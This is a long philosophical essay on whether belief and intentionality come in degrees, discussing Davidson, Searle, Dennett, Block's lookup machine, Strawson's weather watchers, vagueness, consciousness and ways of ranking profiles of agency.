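In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson discusses a story told by the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases the neighbour's cat towards an oak tree. At the last moment the cat swerves and disappears up a maple. The dog doesn't see this, and it rears up against the oak and barks into the branches. Malcolm expects anyone watching to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and he thinks they would very probably be right.

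The oak is also the oldest tree nearby, and the one the cat chose last time. Davidson finds it hard to make sense of asking whether the dog believes that the cat is hiding in the oldest tree, or that the cat has gone back to the tree it chose before. Lois Lane's remarks show that she thinks of one man in two ways, but nothing the dog does seems to show that it thinks of the tree in one of these ways rather than another.

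Perhaps the dog's belief is about that tree, however one describes it. Davidson replies that the dog must still pick the tree out somehow. If the dog thinks of it as a tree, it presumably has other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water, have leaves and burn. He offers no fixed list, but without many such beliefs there would be no reason to call this one a belief about a tree. If we keep asking what else the dog believes, we soon reach beliefs that we have no idea how to look for in a dog.

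Davidson grants that people explain dogs, and even frogs, quite successfully by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, and that nobody has a practical alternative. But an explanation can be justified and still be wrong. Someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles may have no better explanation of one than that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. She would be justified, but Davidson has a better explanation, which is that the missile moves as it does because of the desires and beliefs of the people who built it. He recognises that this comparison doesn't settle the case of dogs. A dog's behaviour is far more varied than a missile's, and nobody has a better explanation of it, so he needs to say what dogs lack.

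### From surprise to language

Davidson imagines that he believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. He is surprised. A creature without beliefs could be startled by a loud noise, but surprise requires noticing a contrast between what one believed and what one now believes. He uses this to argue that only creatures with language have beliefs:

1. Anything that has beliefs can be surprised.
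2. To be surprised, a creature must come to believe that something it believed was false. This is a belief about a belief, so the creature needs the concept of belief.
3. To have the concept of belief, it must grasp that a belief can be true or false, and so that there is a way things are whatever it believes.
4. Only by communicating in language can a creature acquire that idea.
5. So only creatures with language have beliefs.

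Davidson supports the fourth step with an analogy. A person bolted to the ground could tell in which direction many objects lay, but not how far away they were. Someone free to move can view an object from two places and work out the distance. Similarly, two creatures that respond to the same object can compare their responses, and when these fail to match, the idea of a mistake has a use. Davidson admits that he cannot show that language is the only way to reach the idea of objective truth, but he has no idea how else a creature could reach it.

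The second step is also open to doubt. Davidson retells Donald Weiss's thought experiment about Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet who hatches alone on Earth and never meets another creature. Arthur heats an unfamiliar metal and hammers it, but it keeps its shape. He paces, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Weiss takes this as strong evidence that Arthur has reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson agrees that surprise is the right thing to look for, but objects that Weiss describes Arthur's movements in words that already assume he thinks. Still, it is hard to see how being able to talk would have helped Arthur with the metal.

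If the younger children's mistake about Maxi shows that they lack the concept of belief, Davidson's argument also implies that talkative three-year-olds believe nothing. Davidson could reply that having the concept requires less than passing the Maxi test, perhaps only the ability to notice that an expectation has failed. But a dog that gives up on the oak and starts sniffing around the other trees may have that ability too. He could also say that three-year-olds have part of the concept, but that would make his requirement a matter of degree.

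*Animals, thoughts and concepts* rejects Davidson's claim that belief requires the concept of belief, but accepts that his other arguments help show how far thought depends on language. It defends an intermediate position on which animals can have simple thoughts.

### What lies between mindless nature and thought

Davidson has another reason for drawing a line, which is that beliefs come only in large networks. In *The Emergence of Thought* he points out that mice are good at telling cats from trees, lions and snakes. But a mouse lacks the concept of a cat unless it can make sense of mistaking something else for a cat. It would also need related concepts, such as that of an animal or at least of a lasting physical object. Beliefs support one another and give one another content, so a thinker's beliefs must be roughly consistent. Beliefs also require desires, because they show in what a creature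 does. Anything that has one of these states therefore has a great many, and Davidson calls the distinction between having some and having none "dramatic".

Davidson then has trouble explaining how anyone begins to think. Every child passes from a stage without thought to a stage with it, as the human species did. He can describe the first stage in terms of nerves, movements and sounds, and the second in terms of beliefs and desires, but "what we lack is a way of describing what is in between". He thinks it is a mistake to treat an infant's first few words as if she already meant something by them. A mouse with the right vocal cords could learn to say "cheese", but the word would have no meaning for it.

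Davidson does not claim that the line between having thoughts and lacking them is perfectly sharp. He allows for borderline cases in *Rational Animals*, and he ends *The Emergence of Thought* by saying that there is no need to be dogmatic about where thought begins. But he can accept an intermediate stage without calling it a low degree of belief. A stone arch needs a wooden frame to hold it up until the last stone is in, so a half-built arch has many of its stones but doesn't half support itself. On a view like Davidson's, an infant could similarly have more and more of what thought requires without yet having any thoughts.

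The best reply is that no particular belief completes a network of beliefs. Davidson himself says that there is no fixed list of things someone must believe to have a given concept, so he cannot say which belief would complete an infant's network. He also offers a way to measure what comes before thought, based on how scales work. The Mohs scale of hardness records only order, so any ten rising numbers would do as well as the usual ones. Temperature scales leave two things to choose, the zero point and the size of a degree, and weight scales leave only the unit. The fewer choices a scale leaves open, the more information its numbers carry. Similarly, Davidson thinks that the more equally good translations a language has into our own, the less it can express.

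Davidson describes three stages. The simplest language has only names and predicates, and a finite number of sentences. Adding "and", "or", "not" and "if" gives it infinitely many sentences, but an interpreter still doesn't have to match the parts of its simplest sentences to things in the world. The interpreter has to do that only when the language adds "some" and "all", a step Davidson calls a leap and associates with thought.

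Davidson's stages resemble Dennett's story about the thermostat, whose states could stand for fewer and fewer things as it gained senses and tasks. Dennett treats each reduction as a step towards belief, while Davidson treats it as a gain in expressive power and finds no positive evidence until the third stage that speakers ascribe properties to objects. Hutto and Satne (2018), in *Demystifying Davidson*, identify two strands in Davidson's work, one that sets thought apart from the rest of nature and one in which he tries to locate it there. Pérez, in *Is Thought Without Language Possible?*, thinks that Davidson's notion of thought suits problems about knowledge but cannot explain how thought emerged, and looks for continuities instead.

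### Original, derived and "as if" intentionality

The missile seems to have a purpose because its builders had one. Searle's *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) draws a general distinction that covers such cases, by comparing three remarks: that he is thirsty, that a certain French sentence means that the speaker is thirsty, and that his lawn is thirsty. His own thirst has original intentionality, which he calls "intrinsic", because it is a desire to drink however anyone else interprets it. The French sentence has derived intentionality, since it really is about thirst, but only because French speakers use it that way. The lawn has neither kind. Talking as if it wanted water may be useful, but Searle holds that "as if" intentionality is not intentionality at all, even of a weak kind.

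Searle argues that if behaving as if one had a goal were enough for having one, everything in nature would have a mind, which he regards as absurd. Water running downhill, for example, behaves as if it wanted to reach the bottom and were cleverly looking for the easiest route. On his view, the eye and the other additions to Dennett's thermostat make it more useful to talk as if the device had beliefs, but bring it no nearer to having any. For that it would need something of a different kind, which he ties to consciousness.

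Dennett sometimes declines to answer the question. Reducing Suffering's *Cognitive Abilities of Unicellular Organisms* quotes a 2009 passage in which he describes a simple organism, such as an amoeba, that always heads for food or away from poison. He asks whether it is "seeking or just 'seeking'", and says we don't need to decide, because it is a predictable intentional system either way. A supporter of Searle will say that the question may have an answer even if prediction doesn't depend on it. Dennett also remarks that the amoeba seeks its own good, not a human user's, so he too sees a difference between organisms and tools.

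### A vending machine in Panama

In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), Dennett attacks the idea of original intentionality with the example of an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. When a coin of the right size, weight and material goes in, the machine enters a state that he calls Q. If a worthless metal slug puts the machine into Q, it has made an error, because its makers meant Q to register quarters. Suppose someone now ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa is so similar to the American quarter that it also puts the machine into Q. Once its new users have chosen it to accept quarter-balboas, the machine makes an error if an American quarter puts it into Q. What Q is about depends on the job people have given the machine, since nothing inside it has changed.

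Searle can agree with all of this, since the machine's intentionality is plainly derived. But Dennett argues that the same is true of people's intentionality. He imagines someone who builds a robot to carry and protect the freezing capsule in which she wants to sleep until the twenty-fifth century. She can't foresee every danger, so the robot has to find its own energy, make plans and perhaps bargain with other robots. However clever it becomes, its goals exist to serve hers, so a supporter of Searle has to call its intentionality derived. The biologist Richard Dawkins describes organisms as survival machines that natural selection has built to preserve genes. Dennett concludes that if the robot's intentionality is derived because of its origin, ours is derived too.

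An obvious objection to Dennett is that natural selection has no purposes, so it cannot give states meaning the way people give meaning to a French sentence. Dennett agrees that natural selection has no mind. His view requires only that it gives parts of organisms functions, as it gives the heart the function of pumping blood, and that a state is about whatever its function requires it to register. Searle denies that such functions exist in nature. The heart causes blood to circulate, but he thinks this is its function only from the point of view of observers who value survival. If so, Dennett's functions already presuppose minds. Their disagreement therefore depends on whether biological functions are facts about organisms or are assigned by observers.

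Even if Dennett is right, the vending machine does not show that intentionality comes in degrees. The example removes one way of distinguishing people from thermostats, but someone could accept that all aboutness is derived and still hold that nothing without language has beliefs. The robot is a better example of gradual change. Over centuries of learning, it may acquire goals its designer never considered, and it would become less and less natural to trace the content of its states back to her.

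### A sharp line and a fact that does not depend on interpreters

Fodor and Searle claim that there is a sharp line between things that have beliefs and things that don't. They also claim that whether a thing has beliefs is determined by something about that thing, not by how well anyone could interpret it. The two claims are easy to confuse, but neither implies the other.

The line between believers and non-believers could be sharp and still depend on interpreters, as an examination's pass mark depends on the examiners. Davidson comes close to this view. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* explains that, for him, anyone who ascribes beliefs to a subject must interpret the subject as rational. According to Marcia Cavell's introduction to Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004), we have no other concept of what beliefs and desires are "really" like against which to check the best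 interpretation. Davidson does not think this makes them any less objective than temperatures. He allows borderline cases, so his own line is not quite sharp. But someone could sharpen it by holding that a creature has beliefs if and only if an interpreter would need the words "some" or "all" to translate what it says. This would define believers by what an interpreter has to do, and would leave no room for being a believer to a low degree.

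A property can be independent of observers and still have no sharp cut-off. The temperature of bath water does not depend on who measures it, but there is no exact point at which the water becomes hot. Sims thinks of intentionality this way. For him, the activity in a yeast cell is about glucose because of how the cell works, regardless of how anyone interprets it, and no sharp cut-off separates the yeast from a human believer. Someone who believes in inner representations could say the same about a fish that combines only two of its three cues.

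An argument against one claim may therefore not count against the other. The fish and the child who half understands "doctor" make it harder to believe in a sharp line, but neither they nor the vending machine shows that beliefs depend on interpreters. If natural selection gives organisms' states functions, then what those states are about may not depend on anyone's interpretation. To reach the stronger conclusion that beliefs do depend on interpreters, Dennett adds that finding out what natural selection designed something to do is itself a kind of interpretation, and that when two readings fit equally well, there may be no further fact that makes one of them correct.

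## Whether predictable behaviour is enough

Dennett's definition implies that anything thoroughly predictable from the intentional stance has beliefs, and that anything's beliefs and desires make some difference to what it is likely to do. Philosophers have imagined counterexamples to both claims.

### A machine that looks up its answers

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), starts from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for an hour or so and tries to tell which is which. Since a gullible judge might pass almost anything, Block improves the test before attacking it. He drops the judge and asks whether the machine can reply sensibly to whatever anyone might type, supposing for the sake of argument that somebody can define "sensibly". He also asks for an ability, not a tendency, so that people who are paralysed or pretending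 to be stupid still pass. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. His argument has six steps:

1. English has a finite number of words, and people can type only so many of them in an hour. So there are only finitely many conversations that two parties could type in that time.
2. A vast team of programmers could in principle list all the conversations in which one party makes sense throughout. To make the replies convincing, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
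3. A simple machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. When the judge replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on.
4. The machine can therefore reply sensibly to anything the judge types.
5. Yet it has "the intelligence of a toaster".
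6. So being able to behave sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and what happens inside matters too.

The argument also applies to belief. Someone who took the intentional stance towards the machine would credit it with Aunt Bertha's opinions and predict its replies about as well as Aunt Bertha's. Dennett's test for real patterns doesn't exclude the machine either, because its replies contain the pattern however it produces them.

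Block accepts that something could be intelligent without working the way people do. In his example, humans trade with Martians and enjoy their films, and then psychologists discover that Martian minds process information quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians don't think. He claims only that at least one way of producing sensible behaviour, looking it up, is not thinking.

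*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. If this is right, behaviourists can reject the machine without looking inside it. One apparent failing is that the machine can't tell the judge the time, because its programmers finished their work long before. Block considers a similar example, a question about the latest news, and replies that an intelligent castaway couldn't answer it either. He also extends the machine to cover the senses. If a creature's senses can register only finitely many patterns, programmers could in principle list every sequence of them, with a suitable movement for each. A robot with this longer list could read a clock on the wall. In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson describe such a robot, known as Blockhead, with enough entries for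 150 years of life.

### How long the list would be

A conversation of 1,000 words, each chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000, could take 10,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰⁰, forms. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Nearly all of those 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ strings are gibberish, and Block's own estimate leaves most of them out. He takes a figure of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences for the hour, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He also describes a machine that needs less storage because it holds a branching tree with only one reply to each thing the judge might type. If the judge types half of the hundred sentences, only those fifty multiply the possibilities, so the tree has about 10⁷⁵⁰ complete branches. Even if each branch took only one atom to store, the universe would have too few atoms to cover the judge's first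 six sentences.

Block argues that a theory of what intelligence is has to hold in every possible case, including cases that physics rules out. He is responding to the objection that a theory of belief needn't cover a machine so absurd. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson point out that Twin Earth is a useful thought experiment even though nobody expects to find such a planet. They add that the verdict on the machine only extends what people already think about ordinary cases. For example, someone who plays chess by asking an expert about every move does not understand chess, however good the moves are.

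This defeats the reply if predictability is meant to define belief. If predictability is only evidence of belief, as List thinks, the size of the list matters a lot. Block's machine would be too big for the universe, so someone who has talked with a stranger for an hour can ignore the possibility that the stranger is one. A test for belief that failed only for such machines would be excellent, but Block suspects that some smaller devices could fool it too. He suggests combining a modest number of stored conversations with a few verbal tricks, and aiming only to do as well as an ordinary person who gets bored and stops listening. He admits that these shortcuts delay the explosion in size without preventing it.

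### A body run from Mars

Byrne's *Interpretivism* quotes a 1983 thought experiment by Peacocke, in which a computer on Mars controls a brainless human body by radio. The computer holds a vast but finite number of rules, each specifying what a typical person with a certain past would do in response to certain present stimulation. The body therefore behaves in all circumstances exactly as a human being would. Peacocke concludes that it is "just a Martian marionette" and has no beliefs or desires.

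A defender of the criterion might say that it worked in both cases. On this view, the sensible behaviour does come from intelligence, but the intelligence belongs to the programmers or the Martians, and the observer has only attributed it to the wrong thing. Block encourages this reply with the example of Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once, one as White and one as Black, and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones seems brilliant, but the grandmasters are really playing each other. Similarly, if the machine makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it.

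However, Block does not think that makers always deserve the credit. If engineers built a machine that could learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is her own and not her parents'. He thinks the list machine is unintelligent because all it does is search a list, whether or not anyone made it. If an identical machine came into existence by cosmic accident, without any programmers, he thinks it would be just as unintelligent.

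Byrne raises a further problem for anyone who says the body has no mind because Martians control it. The interpreter has to find out which things have minds without being told in advance. If she can't interpret the body until she knows whether thinking beings control it, she must first find out whether the Martians think. But the Martians might be puppets of Venusians, and the Venusians of Plutonians, so she might never finish. Byrne thinks the Martians' intentions and the computer's distance from the body are inessential and misleading parts of the story. He thinks that shrinking the computer and putting it inside the body's skull should make no difference to what we say about the body's mental life, and he regards Peacocke's verdict as debatable.

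Byrne's point also counts against a popular compromise, which Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson call input-output functionalism. On this view, a thing has a mind if something inside it connects what it senses to what it does in the right way, whatever the internal process. The body run from Mars then has no mind, but Blockhead does, because its list is inside it. This implies that moving the Martian computer into the body would give the body beliefs it didn't have before, which is hard to accept.

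### Adding a condition on inner workings

The remaining reply is to let the criterion cover how the behaviour is produced. Dennett suggested one version to Block at a conference in 1978. It defines intelligence as the ability to respond sensibly by a method whose resource needs don't grow explosively as the task gets longer. This seems to exclude the list machine. Block objects that the requirement is ambiguous. If the method must avoid explosive growth altogether, human beings may fail, since our brains may only delay it. If delaying it for long enough is sufficient, a well-designed list machine might pass.

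Block also describes a computer that predicts what a person would do by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body. It might solve the same equations over and over, without a combinatorial explosion, but Block doubts that it thinks. He admits that his case is incomplete, and it is less persuasive than his case against the list, because a computer that tracks every particle in someone's brain is at least tracking the processes that make that person think.

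Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson propose that a thinker's later states must depend in the right way on its earlier ones. Suppose the judge tells Aunt Bertha that her cat has died and twenty minutes later asks how she is feeling. The news changed her, and that change explains her sad reply. The machine's sad reply was already on its tape before anyone mentioned the cat, and the news only determined which part the machine would read next.

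Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, replies that this is still a way for later states to depend on earlier ones. He supposes that before he was born, a demon wrote down in a notebook every way his brain might respond to anything. That record would not stop him from having a mind. He then supposes that his brain can't move from one state to the next by itself, so the demon looks up each new state in the notebook and puts his brain into it. Pelczar thinks he would still have all his beliefs. The first step is convincing, but the second assumes what Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson deny. They can say that when the demon produces each state, Pelczar's thoughts no longer lead to one another, so he has stopped thinking.

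Pelczar also argues from evolution. Natural selection favoured brains for what they make bodies do, and their inner wiring only as a means to that, but it also favoured brains for being intelligent. He concludes that intelligence consists in how a brain's outputs depend on its inputs, not in the wiring that connects them. He recognises that an opponent can accept both claims about natural selection and still say that thinking is partly a matter of how the brain does its job. The opponent can point out that natural selection favoured lungs because they get oxygen into the blood, yet nobody would say that a machine in an operating theatre breathes because it does the same.

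Cameron (2013), in *Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines*, accepts that Block's machine and Peacocke's body have beliefs. She holds that a being has a thought if and only if it is interpretable as having it, and argues that we should distrust the feeling that these two don't think. Block also warns that such feelings are easy to manipulate. He recalls William Lycan's suggestion that a person the size of a molecule, standing in someone's brain and watching other molecules bounce about, might find it absurd that those molecules had anything to do with experience. But the feeling about Block's machine does not seem to come from looking too closely. Once we know that the machine chooses its replies from a list, its method looks no more like thought when we consider the machine as a whole.

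A philosopher who adds an inner condition gives up the claim that anything predictable enough is a believer "whatever its innards". That also means giving up the fourth premise of the argument for degrees, that there is nothing more to having beliefs than meeting the folk-psychological criterion. One could save the premise by counting the inner condition as part of folk psychology, and Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson do say that ordinary people implicitly expect beliefs to develop from earlier beliefs. But then observing something's behaviour could never completely settle whether it believes anything.

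Interpretation could still help to determine what a believer believes. *Varieties of Interpretationism about Belief and Desire* (2021) describes the philosopher Robert Williams's view that a subject believes that P if and only if it is in a distinct inner state that plays the role of a belief, and the interpretation that makes the subject most rational assigns P to that state. Block's machine would presumably fail the first condition, because it has no separate state for believing that the cat is dead, only a place on the tape.

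Adding an inner condition does not rule out degrees. Block says that the machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence needs, and admits that he can't say exactly what richness is, but it sounds like something a device could have more or less of. A program might look up half its replies and work out the other half from what it had learned earlier in the conversation, so that its later states depended on its earlier ones only part of the time. Even under Bennett's unity condition, the pure list is not a clear case, because it works by one simple search but has an astronomical number of separate entries.

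### Wanting without being disposed to act

The opposite objection is that the criterion excludes real believers. Block mentions people who are paralysed, and Putnam's imaginary "super-super-spartans", who feel pain but have no disposition to show it. Galen Strawson goes further in *Mental Reality* (1994), where he imagines "weather watchers", intelligent creatures that are fixed to the ground and passionately interested in the local weather. They might long for the sun to come out, but they have never had anything like muscles or a voice, and they are not disposed to act at all. If such creatures are possible, a creature can want things without any tendency to act, and an observer who predicted only their movements would have no use for the intentional stance.

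A natural response is that the weather watchers would act if they could. Milligan objects in *Whimsical Desires* that this makes the link between desire and action too easy to establish. If any circumstances can count as the trigger for a disposition, then everyone who wants something is trivially disposed to bring it about, since they would do so if they were able to and nothing else got in the way. Cameron limits which circumstances count. On her account, a subject is interpretable if at least one suitable situation would provide enough evidence of the thought, even if the actual situation provides none. For someone who is paralysed, an obvious suitable situation is one in which they have recovered.

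A suitable situation is harder to find for a weather watcher. A surgeon would have to give it limbs and connect them to its brain, and there is no natural way to do this. Depending on the connections, the longing for sun would make it reach towards the sky or curl up. Its behaviour would then reveal the surgeon's choices as much as its own desires.

Dennett could instead ask what makes it true that the watcher wants sun and not rain, since the story only stipulates that it does. Roughley reports in *Wanting and Affect* that Strawson thinks wanting is more closely connected with pleasure and displeasure than with action. The watcher would presumably be pleased when the clouds parted and disappointed when they closed. Roughley agrees that the story defeats the view that wanting is at its core a disposition to act, but questions Strawson's support for the link with pleasure. Schwitzgebel's version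 of dispositionalism can also account for the watchers, because it counts dispositions to feel and infer as well as to act.

A supporter of the intentional stance can do something similar. Someone who could observe the watcher's brain might predict its inner changes by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. When a gap appears in the clouds, she predicts that the creature will expect sun and that its mood will lift. The criterion then gives the right answer, but only because it now covers inner events as well as behaviour. A criterion based on behaviour alone therefore has trouble with both the machine, which behaves well but seems to lack something inside, and the watchers, which have what matters inside but do not behave at all.

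### Being described as a believer and being predicted as one

People describe many things as having beliefs and desires even when this doesn't help predict what those things will do. Block's example is a program by Joseph Weizenbaum, about two hundred lines long, that imitates a psychiatrist. It looks for key words and ranks them. Given "My father is afraid of everybody", it ignores "everybody" and asks what else comes to mind when the user thinks of her father. If it finds no key word, it may return to an earlier sentence that contained "my". Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private.

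Someone who thinks the program wants to understand her will often predict its responses wrongly. She would expect it to notice if she contradicted herself about her father, but it has no means of doing so. Knowing the list of key words would help her predict its responses much better. The program is therefore easy to describe from the intentional stance but not very predictable from it.

Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed how readily people attribute intentions to moving shapes in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). They showed 34 students a short film in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door, and asked them only to write down what happened. One student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. All the others described the shapes as living things, mostly people, and many wrote of fights and chases. These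 descriptions do not show that the shapes wanted anything, since the film-makers moved them by hand. The students also did not have to predict the next scene, so the study did not test whether their descriptions were useful for prediction.

In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (2019), Serena Marchesi and colleagues studied how people explain the behaviour of a humanoid robot called iCub. Their 106 participants saw 34 short sequences of photographs in which the robot did things such as reach for an object. Each sequence appeared above two explanations, one referring to the robot's mechanism and the other to its mind. Participants moved a slider towards the explanation they found more plausible, with 0 for wholly mechanical and 100 for wholly mental. The average was about 41, so people leaned towards the mechanical explanations but gave the mental ones considerable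 weight.

That 41 measures what people thought of photographs, not what the robot could do, so it shouldn't be read as a degree of intentionality. A score near the middle might also mean that a participant was unsure, or that she found both explanations plausible, as one can with a human being. The students who saw the film agreed much more about two triangles and a disc, which are certainly no better candidates for having minds than the robot.

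Conversely, the imaginary chess computer in the Game of Life is quite predictable from the intentional stance, but a person watching the cells would see only flickering squares. A criterion based on what people find natural to say would count the triangles as intentional but not the chess computer. Dennett's criterion avoids this objection because it depends on how well the predictions would work.

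### Findings that would favour each side

To test prediction directly, experimenters could give one group of people a description of a system's supposed beliefs and desires and another group a description of its design, then ask both to predict what the system will do in situations neither group has seen. If the first group did consistently better, the system would have passed a real test of the criterion. If the first group did worse, as it probably would with Weizenbaum's program, the belief-desire description would be just a vivid way of talking.

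Investigators could then look inside the systems that passed. If all of them turned out to have states that build on one another, as Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson require, predictability would be good evidence of belief in practice, and whether it also defines belief would matter less. A system that passed in a wide range of unfamiliar situations but worked mainly by looking things up would support Block's argument far more than his imaginary machine does, because nobody could dismiss it as impossible.

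An experiment could test why people are reluctant to call Block's machine a thinker. Participants could read versions of the story that vary the source of the list (programmers or an accident) and the location of the machinery (on Mars or inside a skull). If their verdicts changed with these details, Cameron would have a stronger case for distrusting those verdicts. If participants consistently refused to call the machine a thinker when it only searched a list, but called it one when it worked out its own replies, that would support Block's diagnosis.

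## Whether unclear cases show real degrees, and how degrees could be measured

The argument for degrees relies on cases where nobody can say whether something has beliefs, such as Dennett's thermostat after a few additions, or an infant who has just begun to talk. But a question can lack a clear answer without being a matter of degree. The table gives four possible explanations for an unclear answer and applies them to belief and to baldness, a standard example in discussions of vagueness.

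| What explains the unclear answer | Baldness | Having beliefs and desires |
|---|---|---|
| A sharp line that nobody can find | The loss of one particular hair makes a man bald, but nobody can know which | One addition turns the thermostat into a believer, but nobody can know which |
| A vague line | Some men are neither definitely bald nor definitely not | For some months, an infant neither definitely has beliefs nor definitely lacks them |
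| One quantity that varies | One man has 90,000 hairs and another has 100,000 | One animal can use two kinds of clue to find food and another can use ten |
| Several quantities that vary separately | One man has more hairs, another has thicker ones | A hunting mammal is more coherent than a badly run committee, but has fewer beliefs about beliefs |

Epistemicists, such as the philosopher Timothy Williamson, think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can find. Their main argument is that if every statement is either true or false, then "he is bald" is true or false of a man with any given number of hairs, so at some point a single hair must make the difference. Most people find this hard to believe, but their hesitation over some men doesn't refute it, because they would hesitate whether the boundary was vague or sharp but hidden.

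An epistemicist can therefore say that one of the additions turned the thermostat into a believer. This would not help Fodor or Davidson much, because they think something important changes at the line, such as a creature starting to make inferences or to grasp that a belief can be false. A hidden line need not mark an important change. Epistemicists think "bald" has a hidden line too, and nothing important happens to a man when he crosses it.

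Having a vague boundary is also different from coming in degrees. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, points out that cars, bicycles and buses all seem to be vehicles equally, although it is unclear whether a motor home with its wheels off or a piece of cardboard used as a sled is a vehicle. Having money is roughly the reverse, because people either have some or have none, but those who have some differ enormously in how much. "Intentional subject" might work like "vehicle". A dog, a child and a philosopher could then all be believers to the same extent, even if a yeast cell were a borderline case.

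To show real degrees, a defender of degrees has to find differences among clear cases as well. Clear cases differ in many ways in how fully they meet the conditions for intentionality, but these differences may not be enough. Schwitzgebel describes baldness, for example, as a categorical property with a graded basis. The number, length and thickness of a man's hairs all vary gradually, but we still use "bald" mainly to sort men into groups. Philosophers could similarly agree that every condition for intentionality comes in degrees and still disagree about whether being an intentional subject does. If being an intentional subject is just meeting those conditions, as the argument for degrees assumes, they would be disagreeing only about how to use the term.

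An answer can also be unclear because speakers have never needed a word to distinguish between two kinds of thing. Schwitzgebel quotes an example from the philosopher David Papineau, who imagines that the Inuit began using a petroleum product that looked and worked just like whale oil. Their word for whale oil may have meant only oil from whales, or anything that looked and worked like it, and perhaps nothing in their earlier practice settled which. Similarly, our use of "belief" might not settle whether having beliefs means being predictable or having the right inner states. Block's machine would then be an unclear case without being halfway along any scale, since it would be fully predictable and have none of the right inner states.

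### If belief requires consciousness

Searle ties belief to consciousness, and many philosophers think that consciousness has no borderline cases. *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by Michael Tye, compares consciousness to a light, which is definitely on even when it is dim. Similarly, a creature either feels something, however faintly, or feels nothing. If belief requires consciousness and consciousness has no borderline cases, it may seem to follow that there are no borderline believers.

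Even if belief requires consciousness and consciousness has no borderline cases, belief could still have them, because something vague can have a sharp requirement. A large prime number has to be prime, and no number is a borderline prime, but there is no sharp line between large primes and small ones. To rule out borderline believers, a philosopher would have to add that being conscious is enough for having beliefs. That is much less plausible, since a creature that felt only a dull ache would not seem to believe anything. Without this addition, the argument shows at most that nothing unconscious has beliefs, and some conscious creatures could still be unclear cases.

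Schwitzgebel also rejects the claim that consciousness has no borderline cases. He argues that there are only four possibilities: nothing is conscious, everything is, a sharp line divides conscious things from the rest, or some things are borderline. He finds the first two highly counterintuitive, so he argues mostly against a sharp line. Most scientific theories explain consciousness by something that varies gradually, such as how widely information is available within the brain, so a sharp line would have to fall at an exact point in that variation. *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* adds that an AI system could make information available to some of its processes and not others.

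If crossing the line into consciousness made a big difference, many other things should change at the same moment, as when water freezes. Schwitzgebel finds no such moment in infant development or in comparisons between species, and falling asleep does not always involve one either. If crossing the line instead brought only the faintest flicker of experience, some creature should have just that flicker. A lizard is a poor candidate because it can see a good deal, so its visual experiences, if it has any, are presumably richer than a single grey dot. The same goes for ants and snails. The search soon leads to things as simple as thermostats, and so almost to the view that everything is conscious.

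The main objection is that nobody can imagine a borderline experience. Schwitzgebel thinks this is an unfair demand, because there is nothing definite that such a state would be like. He compares it to refusing to believe in a shade that is only sort of green until someone matches it to a sample of definite green. The philosopher Michael Antony objects that to understand a vague word, people must be able to imagine a series of cases running from clear examples to clear non-examples. They can do this for "bald" by picturing men with less and less hair, but he says nobody can do it for consciousness. Schwitzgebel answers that we may understand consciousness only partly, just as people in 1500 had a poor idea of what gold was but still used the word to talk about a real substance.

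This is a good answer to the objection about imagination. But Schwitzgebel's positive case assumes that consciousness depends on physical or functional processes of the kind scientists study, and someone who rejects that assumption can still hold that the line between conscious and non-conscious is sharp. Even if he is right that the line is vague, it doesn't follow that some creatures are more conscious than others.

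### Why a profile may not give a ranking

If intentionality comes in degrees, we might expect to be able to say which of two things has more of it. Suppose system A scores 3 for flexibility and 1 for coherence, while system B scores 1 for flexibility and 2 for coherence. If both conditions have equal weight, A averages 2 and B averages 1.5. If coherence has three times the weight of flexibility, A averages 1.5 and B averages 1.75. The order reverses when flexibility's share of the total weight falls below one-third, and the scores don't determine what that share should be.

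A system C that scored 3 for flexibility and 2 for coherence would rank above both A and B under any positive weights. Without weights, one profile ranks above another only if it is at least as good on every condition and better on at least one.

Comparing the averages also makes sense only if the sizes of the gaps between scores are meaningful. If the scores record only order, like those on the Mohs scale, we could relabel a coherence score of 2 as 5 without changing anyone's rank on coherence. B's average with equal weights would then be 3, and B would overtake A.

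Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, accepts that some profiles cannot be ranked. He describes the agency of animals and AI systems along five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness: seeking out certain states in many situations and maintaining them despite disturbances.
- Autonomy: starting to act without someone else's prompting, and relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge.
- Efficacy: affecting the world without someone else's help.
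- Planning: making decisions that depend on one another, over longer or shorter periods.
- Intentionality: acting for reasons. This is not the aboutness of beliefs and desires, although Dung thinks that acting for reasons involves having beliefs.

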